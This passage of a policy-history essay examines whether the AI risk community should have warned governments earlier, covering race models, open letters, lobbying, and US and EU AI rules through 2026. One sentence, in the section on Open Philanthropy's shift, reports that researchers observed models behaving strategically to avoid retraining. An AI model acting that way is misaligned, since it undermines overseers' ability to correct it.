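| AI is safer if it advances quickly now | Possibly, but she knew of no decisive analysis |
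| People alive today would miss AI's benefits | Narrower AI could still do a lot for medicine |

Much of the essay is about how common it is to hold back a technology. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have all largely avoided human cloning, without any explicit agreement that Grace knew of. Her answer about regulators is less convincing, because it addresses only part of the earlier worry. A clumsy law may well slow AI down, but Flynn and Karnofsky had also feared that it would be hard to repeal or would drive research abroad.

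Her answer about racing bears most directly on whether to warn governments. She imagined two sides that can each build advanced AI or hold back. Building costs 1 unit. If only one side builds and the AI works, that side takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is also a probability p of a disaster in which both sides lose 10. When p is 50%, one side can expect these results on average:

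| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---:|---:|
| It holds back | 0 | −10 |
| It builds | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other. If the other side holds back, holding back (0) beats building (−1), and if the other side builds, building (−6) beats holding back (−10). For any value of p, building alone is worth:

10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p.

This is positive when p is below 45%, and then each side builds regardless of what the other does, as in an ordinary arms race. Between 45% and 90%, each wants to do what the other does. Above 90%, neither wants to build. Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact percentages mean nothing. But the early worry about warning governments was mostly that officials would hear that AI was powerful and race to build it. A good warning also raises an official's estimate of p, and an official who believes that AI could kill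 everyone has a reason to hold back, provided he expects his rivals to do so too.

Grace suspected that people also had motives they were less willing to defend. She thought some hoped to live long enough to enjoy what advanced AI might bring, or found building minds too interesting to oppose. Others disliked conflict, or heard "slow down AI" and thought of sabotage rather than urging companies to agree on when to pause. She agreed with another writer that the subject had been close to taboo.

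Two people who knew the community well disagreed about that in a LessWrong discussion of her essay. Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI for academia in about 2017, had been telling people ever since that the public could easily understand the danger. He felt that the community received this badly, and thought he had even heard people who hoped to regulate AI called "delusional". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that people had suggested cooperating with outsiders all the time, and had disagreed about which plans would work. If there was a taboo, evidently not everyone observed it.

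### The public appeals of 2023

The release of ChatGPT did not immediately persuade the community's main funder to press for regulation, even though it let millions of people try an advanced AI system. Twelve weeks later, on 24 February 2023, Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *How major governments can help with the most important century* that he was still nervous about most ways governments could get involved. He thought they found it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer made sense, and were far too concerned with beating other countries. He added in a footnote that even a very influential person can't easily predict what a government will end up doing.

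He did suggest that governments hire people who understood the greatest risks, gather intelligence on AI in other countries, help companies protect their systems from theft, and pay for alignment research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation. He also told them to avoid premature action, including spending more to make AI more capable. Flynn could have endorsed much of this in 2017.

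A month later, in March 2023, FLI asked for much more in an open letter, which called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies would not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the letter gathered over 30,000 signatures and drew strong criticism from many people who worked on AI policy. The paper describes a growing conflict between people worried about the harm AI was already doing and people worried about more powerful future systems. FLI had kept these two groups on the same side in Brussels by arguing for product safety without mentioning extinction.

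Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine that month he proposed shutting down all the large computer clusters used to train advanced AI and capping the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wrote that countries that agreed to this should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Less than a year earlier he had written that the danger "isn't primarily a social-political problem". He had expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later. He had allowed one exception, a severe halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth, and his proposal in *Time* was close to that.

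One LessWrong user described a more complete change of mind soon after the article appeared. Before ChatGPT, the user had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI, for fear that they would invest in it and bring it sooner. After ChatGPT set off a race between companies, the user came to see talking to governments as one of the best ways to avoid a catastrophe. Silence had been meant to prevent a race, so it offered much less protection once one had started without governments. The user wanted officials to have a plan ready so that they could shut down dangerous projects within weeks if an AI system did something frightening.

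In May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no policy proposals, so people who disagreed about the pause could sign it. The heads of the three leading laboratories, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, signed it, which made it much harder to dismiss extinction as a fringe concern.

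### Could they have spoken sooner?

Later that year, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Oliver Habryka and OliviaJ discussed whether the community should have been more open. OliviaJ had worked for about half a year at Conjecture, Connor Leahy's AI company, before moving to Washington.

Habryka said that for about five years the people working on AI governance had usually been "the loudest voices" urging others to talk less about existential risk, stay out of the media and not approach powerful people. They were afraid of looking like clowns and ruining later chances. In one of his explanations, people stopped listening to this advice after FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, because the fraud there had discredited the movement's cautious consensus. They then spoke out, which by his account changed policy. He guessed that they could have done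 so at least a year earlier, and perhaps in 2015, when Musk, Gates and Hassabis were all interested.

He also offered a rival explanation, in which everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and anyone who had spoken earlier "would have been laughed out of the room". The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because FTX collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The comparison with 2015 is also doubtful, because Musk raised the subject with President Obama that year and with the state governors in 2017, and neither attempt led to regulation.

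OliviaJ doubted that people could have spoken loudly before ChatGPT without provoking the reaction they feared. She had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk. She disliked asking everyone to avoid journalists, but leaned towards approving of silence when people feared that governments would speed up AI.

A commenter who worked at OpenAI was more critical, arguing that the pessimists had been far too gloomy about governments before ChatGPT, in ways that some people had pointed out at the time, and should therefore trust their own theories less. One of the pessimists replied that it was too early to judge, since governments might still do something disastrous. Habryka himself said in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a discussion with Nate Soares of MIRI, that the world was grappling with AGI more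 than he had expected, "though not necessarily better".

The commenter who thought it too early to judge also said the earlier pessimism came mainly from having no policies to ask for. Between about 2018 and 2021, this person knew of no policy that seemed likely to help, and disliked seeing effective altruists seek positions of power without admitting that they had no policies to carry out. The commenter thought it would have been better if they had said plainly that gaining influence was the first half of a plan and that somebody still had to work out the second.

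Whether it is fair to say that no useful policy was available depends on what counts as useful. *Future Proof* had made several sensible proposals by 2021, and FLI was drafting amendments to the AI Act by early 2022. None of these would have stopped a company from building an AGI it couldn't control, so the claim is fair if a useful policy had to do that, but not if monitoring and expert staff would have been enough.

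### Why nobody had a plan ready

A LessWrong member started a separate discussion in 2023 by asking why the community had no plans waiting "in the basement of the Pentagon" when public interest arrived. Several people accepted the criticism. One, who had spent years building websites to explain AI safety, said that the movement had many more thinkers than doers, and that the thinkers had sometimes discouraged broad outreach.

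Others thought the question relied on hindsight. The community had been tiny, and for fifteen years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care, with no sign of a sudden change. A media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years as the arguments and possible requests changed. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had long expected alignment to become mainstream gradually, with the community asking for more as more people agreed. If he had foreseen how suddenly it would happen, he would have wanted "huge asks" ready in advance.

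One participant rejected the premise altogether. Extinction from AI had become a semi-respectable concern within months, newspapers were often sympathetic, and the British government was paying for safety research. The participant credited all this to twenty years of groundwork by the community. That groundwork included public writing such as *Superintelligence* as well as quiet research, so its success does little to support restraint.

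### The charge of dishonesty

In October 2023 Leahy and Gabe objected to the quiet approach on moral grounds, defining lying broadly enough to include hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others. They also thought the approach was bad strategy, because people who kept quiet for fear that a demand to stop AGI would sound extreme helped make it sound extreme, which made it harder for anyone else to say.

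One reader supported the accusation with Altman's testimony to the Senate that May. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 warning about humanity's existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. After another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". However, the accusation doesn't apply to people who never thought that AGI work should stop.

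Conjecture itself had not always favoured open conflict. In *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, habryka and Gabriel Alfour recount that Alfour asked LessWrong in 2022 to delete some comments on a post by an OpenAI employee. According to habryka, the comments were critical of OpenAI, and Alfour argued that such public criticism made diplomacy with the company harder. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture.

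Habryka and OliviaJ, who drew the line in a different place from Leahy and Gabe, sympathised with people who left out existential risk because it takes too long to explain in a meeting. But Habryka objected when people in Washington asked their friends to hide how they knew one another. He also criticised an answer Jason Matheny gave at a hearing. A senator who had already raised apocalyptic risks asked how likely they were and how soon they might come, and Matheny said he didn't know. Habryka thought this was evasive, though it may have been true. Tyre wrote in *All of Eli Tyre's Comments + Replies* that it would be a lie to answer a direct question about an AI takeover in a way that implied a lower risk than one privately believed.

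OliviaJ was more troubled by tone. Officials often heard that AI had immense potential and immense risks, and that a government should balance innovation and safety. To her, this didn't sound like it came from someone who thought everybody might die, though she didn't call it lying. She doubted that officials who heard it would take a 10% chance of catastrophe seriously.

The charge of dishonesty fits some of the behaviour in Washington better than it fits the original decision to wait. Writing under their own names, Flynn, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser published their reasons for not proposing laws, and any official could have read them.

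### From research to political will

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does not describe its early caution as a mistake. Berger and Oehlsen explain that it funded research, institutions and training because nobody knew which policies would help, and they quote Muehlhauser's doubts from 2020. They say that AI then improved quickly, experts came to agree more about the worst dangers, and researchers began to observe some of those dangers in real systems, including models that behaved strategically to avoid retraining. They now think that governments have many policies they "can and should use right now", and they value work that raises public awareness of the risks.

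Open Philanthropy has also become more comfortable with competition between countries. In 2019 it worried that American officials cared too much about staying ahead, but Berger and Oehlsen call it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian states. They don't discuss whether approaching governments earlier would have been better.

In 2017 Flynn argued that research must come before recommendations. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that this order no longer makes sense, because good safety practices already exist but companies don't apply them and governments don't require them. Its author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations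 consultation on AI, fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risk, although about 7% raised some form of losing control of AI.

The author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and admits the conflict of interest. The estimate about policymakers rests largely on personal experience. The submissions are stronger evidence, but many of the organisations that sent them presumably work on other problems and had no fears to hide. A clearer example is a joint letter from about ten groups, most of which had signed a call for international limits on AI. The groups named no specific risk in the letter, in case officials who disagreed stopped reading.

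If the essay is right, waiting had a drawback that Flynn's argument left out. Researchers can publish a finding once and others can build on it, but one meeting with a minister's adviser changes almost nothing. Officials usually have to hear the same point several times, from people who don't seem to be working together, and that takes years. A community that starts talking to them only when its proposals are ready will therefore find few people willing to adopt them. Yet the essay also says that rejecting a mass move into outreach was probably reasonable on the evidence of 2022, and accepts that raising the alarm without a concrete request can encourage racing.

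*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues that the community was too vocal rather than too quiet. It claims that people who feared superintelligence inspired OpenAI and other laboratories by spreading the belief that it is achievable and supremely powerful, and that they are now spreading the same belief among Western governments. On this view, researchers had good reason to fear warning officials and should not have started doing so.

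There is also some evidence that plain talk of extinction doesn't move the public much. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial from March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. A month earlier, about 300 people had attended a London protest by PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on the subject. It was the group's biggest protest so far. The trial tested members of the public after they had read briefly about AI, and a minister who hears the same warning from a trusted scientist may well react differently.

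## Whether the feared harms followed once governments engaged, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, an American commission has proposed a national race to AGI, a well-funded opposition to AI safety advocates has formed, and governments have adopted rules that they soon withdrew or wanted to change. These events closely resemble the races, backlash and bad law that people in the AI risk community had feared causing. But by then the community was only one of several influences on governments. ChatGPT had shown everyone what AI companies could build, those companies had a lot of money at stake, and the United States and China were already rivals over chips. The reasons officials gave for their decisions are the best available evidence of how much the community's warnings influenced them.

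### The proposal for a national AGI project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed almost exactly what the early theorists had feared. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give the project's supplies national priority. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

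The commissioners gave "U.S. AGI leadership" as the goal. Their recommendation doesn't mention that people might lose control of AGI, and their introduction is about China's trade practices, its armed forces and its pressure on Taiwan. Critics pointed out that the almost 800-page report contains no evidence that China was racing to build AGI, although one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that it was. The idea of AGI had circulated in the AI risk community for years, but by 2024 the commissioners could have got it from any leading AI company. OpenAI had published its own proposals for American AI strategy the week before, and it also wanted more government funding.

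Some effective altruists nevertheless blamed their own movement. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays that predicted a government AGI project and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Many of his ideas came from the AI risk community. It isn't clear that the commissioners relied on his essays. If they did, a member of the community helped start the push for a race, but he did so by arguing for an American lead, not by issuing a warning that officials misunderstood.

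The commission could only advise, and at the end of 2026 private companies still ran the leading AGI projects.

### Leadership as a reason for and against rules

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) traces the name to Trump's efforts to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", though it also sounds like the title of Bostrom's book. The task force coordinates federal work on AI and doesn't build anything itself. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

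Trump said the force would protect the interests of all Americans, consult public interest groups and religious organisations, and make sure that America continued to lead in a technology "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Open Philanthropy had used the same comparison to define transformative AI. But company executives also make it, and Trump had met several of them at the White House the week before, when he said they had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. None of this suggests that he took the idea of a race from people who were warning about extinction.

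According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump had delayed an executive order earlier in 2026 that would have set up a voluntary reporting system for new AI models, because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. This supports the part of the early theory that has held up best, which is that a government that thinks of AI as a race gives up precautions to stay ahead, as the teams do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

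People connected with the community probably added to the contest over chips. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive order due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He was speaking to his own staff and may have exaggerated their influence. If he was right, though, the community intensified the rivalry by giving expert advice privately, which many of its members had considered safer than public warnings.

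The American government has since tightened its limits on chip exports and then moved to loosen them, without any obvious prompting from the community. In its last days the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which limited exports of advanced chips. According to Lawfare, the rule also covered the weights of AI models, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. Both administrations wanted the United States to lead but disagreed about whether selling less abroad would help.

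### Complaints about hidden influence

The community's new presence in Washington soon attracted press attention. In October 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded groups had recently appeared there and that most had links to effective altruism. The same month, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which investigated the fellowships that Open Philanthropy had started and the Horizon Institute now ran.

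Politico found more than a dozen fellows working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence to work on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Tim Stretton, who studies congressional ethics at a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and both companies might gain from how Congress wrote the rules.

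Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, answered that the fellowship pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed a range of views. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that money was a motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller rivals. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought a licensing system would instead favor the few large companies that could afford to comply.

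Raji also objected to the warnings themselves. She and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. In 2016, Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to react in a similar way. But much of the article was about secrecy. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND had sent a detailed licensing proposal to other policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked the groups to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was unfinished. "It's all kind of hidden," Venkatasubramanian said of the network, "and that's, I think, a problem." A public campaign would have avoided this criticism, though it would have drawn others.

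The article did not force the fellows out, and some senators took the message seriously. Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". More serious opposition came from companies. A later Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch.

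The same article quoted Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out and had called for regulation. A year later he was less sure, saying he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm" before he could legislate. Governor Ducey had raised much the same objection with Musk in 2017. So even after ChatGPT, a frightened legislator could lose interest if nobody showed him a specific danger that a law could address.

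### From safety at Bletchley to opportunity in Paris

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By February 2025, when the series reached Paris, it was called the AI Action Summit, and Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone suggests new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI as reasons for the change. She was working at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and had observed British policy closely, and she doesn't list resentment of safety advocates as a reason.

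In 2023 a CSER researcher, after taking comments from colleagues, warned that the AI risk community might be winning attention too early. The public had heard that AI might cause extinction, and often had the impression that this would happen soon. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the alarm might look foolish by 2028, just as the danger became serious, and politicians who had risked their reputations by supporting the cause would be hard to persuade again. He suggested that advocates admit how uncertain the timing was and avoid antagonising people who worked on present harms. Others doubted his warning because they expected AI to keep doing impressive things and few people to conclude that the worry had been silly.

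So far the doubters look closer to the truth. Interest did fall, but it did so within 15 months, too soon for anyone to have decided that a prediction about the next decade had failed. It rose again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was very good at hacking. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the June 2026 executive order on AI to this announcement. Officials responded to what they could see AI doing, as East Asian officials had after AlphaGo.

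The White House has also attacked safety advocates directly. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. The quarrel escalated in February 2026. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the government from using its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company.

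In 2020 Aguirre dismissed the fear that opposing autonomous weapons would antagonise the American military. That fear now looks more reasonable. But Anthropic was a supplier refusing a customer, which is a sharper conflict than a campaign for a treaty, and the government had other disagreements with the company.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The largest organised reaction came in the 2026 midterm elections, through super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million spent by AI super PACs across 68 seats in Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The founders of Andreessen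 Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife were also among its main donors.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the non-profit behind it, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The two sides fought hardest in a Democratic primary in Manhattan over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, while Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all pro-safety groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night, Lasher told both companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

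Neither side got much for its money. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost, though *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the figure at $4.1 million. Public First helped to defeat a Republican congressman in Colorado, but its favourite in an Alabama primary went on to lose the general election. The same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress. The public mood had clearly turned against the industry more than against its critics, although the votes on data centres were not about extinction.

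Advocates did provoke the fight over Bores, in the sense that he became a target for helping to pass a safety law. But companies also spend money on elections when nobody is campaigning about extinction. By White's count, cryptocurrency companies spent more than $64 million against Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, over a different kind of regulation. AI companies would probably have fought any costly rule, whoever proposed it.

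### Which rules lasted

In 2017 Flynn feared that a mistaken AI policy would be very hard to reverse. American policy since 2023 has instead been fairly easy to reverse. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

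| Measure | Kind of measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Commerce Department rule | Tightened in 2023 and later partly loosened |
| US order on AI, October 2023 | Presidential order | Revoked within 15 months |
| EU duties on general-purpose AI, 2024 | Legislation | In force since August 2025 |
| US AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Commerce Department rule | Abandoned after about four months |
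| US controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Letter to the company | Lifted in under three weeks |

The table suggests that how long a rule lasts depends on who made it. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, while changing the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, the Parliament and the member states to agree.

The final Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Its preamble mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", which FLI had left out of its proposals in 2022. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone many of the Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by more than a year. It did not propose to postpone the main duties on general-purpose models. Lock-in has therefore occurred in Europe,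 although someone worried about catastrophe would probably be glad that the rules on general-purpose models have lasted.

The Act's history also shows that waiting can make regulation harder to pass. France had brought general-purpose systems into the Council's draft, but by November 2023 it had a promising AI company of its own, Mistral, and joined Germany and Italy in proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed on binding duties a few weeks later, but they might well have dropped the idea if the Council had not accepted the principle of regulating these systems before ChatGPT. That risk was one of Brundage's reasons for hurrying in 2017.

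If a government can repeal a mistake, the case for waiting is weaker. In the earlier example, a permanent law that was equally likely to do good or harm worth 1 was worth 0 on average, and waiting was worth 0.5. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the government repeals the law if it proves harmful, and ignore any damage done before then. Passing it today is worth:

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

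Waiting is then only slightly better, and even a modest chance that someone less careful will act first makes acting early the better choice. But the American repeals were different. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order before he was elected, and he did so for political reasons, not because research had shown that it did harm. When a new government removes good and bad rules alike, early action risks less but also achieves less.

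### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The American government made its harshest AI rule in a hurry. Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to let officials examine new models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and experts defending allied countries against hackers, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone.

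Commercial and technical concerns reportedly triggered the restrictions. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a newspaper report that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic said officials believed they knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the weakness narrow and no worse than those of other models on sale. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later.

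The June directive was the kind of rushed regulation that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had feared. It kept a tool for finding software flaws from people whose job was to fix them, and it came from an administration that was loosening its controls on advanced chips. Early advocacy can't have caused the haste. If anything, officials could have designed and tested a procedure for recalling a dangerous model years earlier, which might have prevented it.

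Lawfare calls the directive the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It may matter more as a precedent than as a rule, because companies know that officials could do this again after the ban ends. The Center for American Progress and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, seldom agree about regulation, but both concluded that the government was now running something like a licensing system despite its own order. Alstott and Matheny had promoted licensing in 2023, but they wanted a law with published requirements.

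### What engagement achieved

The clearest gains are the institutions that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States soon followed. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before and after release. These institutes do much of what *Future Proof* recommended in 2021.

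Both institutes survived the loss of interest in safety but were renamed in 2025, the British one as the AI Security Institute and the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Whittlestone points out that this kind of work also appeals to governments that care mainly about innovation or national security, because it helps them spot new uses of AI and foreign threats. The tests are still largely voluntary, and an institute that finds a serious problem has little power to stop a release.

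The community is easier to link to these gains than to the harms. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The proposal for a Manhattan Project, by contrast, came from commissioners preoccupied with China. In November 2026 the British government called on other countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. This is only an appeal so far, but it addresses the community's central fear, and ministers made it after the American government had shown little enthusiasm for the subject for almost two years.

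### How far this applies to 2016

An official in 2016 would have heard little about superintelligence, so a warning from advocates might have influenced him more than it would have in 2024, for better or worse. But he would have found it much harder to start a race. The 2024 commission could propose contracts with companies that already had large models, chips and data centres. In 2016 nobody knew which methods would lead to general AI, so a government that wanted a crash programme wouldn't have known what to buy.

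Advocates who engaged governments before 2023 would also have met less organised resistance and more ridicule. No AI company was selling language models, so none had $100 million to spend on elections to prevent their regulation. Events since 2023 are poor evidence of how much damage the ridicule would have done.

Any detailed law from 2016 would probably have become outdated. The European Commission's 2021 draft did not properly cover GPT-3, which was already a year old, and lawmakers could correct this fairly easily only because the text was still a draft. This supports Flynn's caution about detailed rules, but it is not an argument against a monitoring office or a research budget, because neither depends on predicting the technology correctly.

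The American evidence also has fewer independent cases than it seems to, because the same Trump administration revoked the 2023 order, dropped the diffusion rule, sent Vance to Paris, and imposed and then lifted the controls on Anthropic. If the 2024 election had gone differently, some of these measures might have looked permanent. Advocates in 2016 would have faced the same uncertainty, since anything President Obama ordered that October would have passed to Trump three months later.
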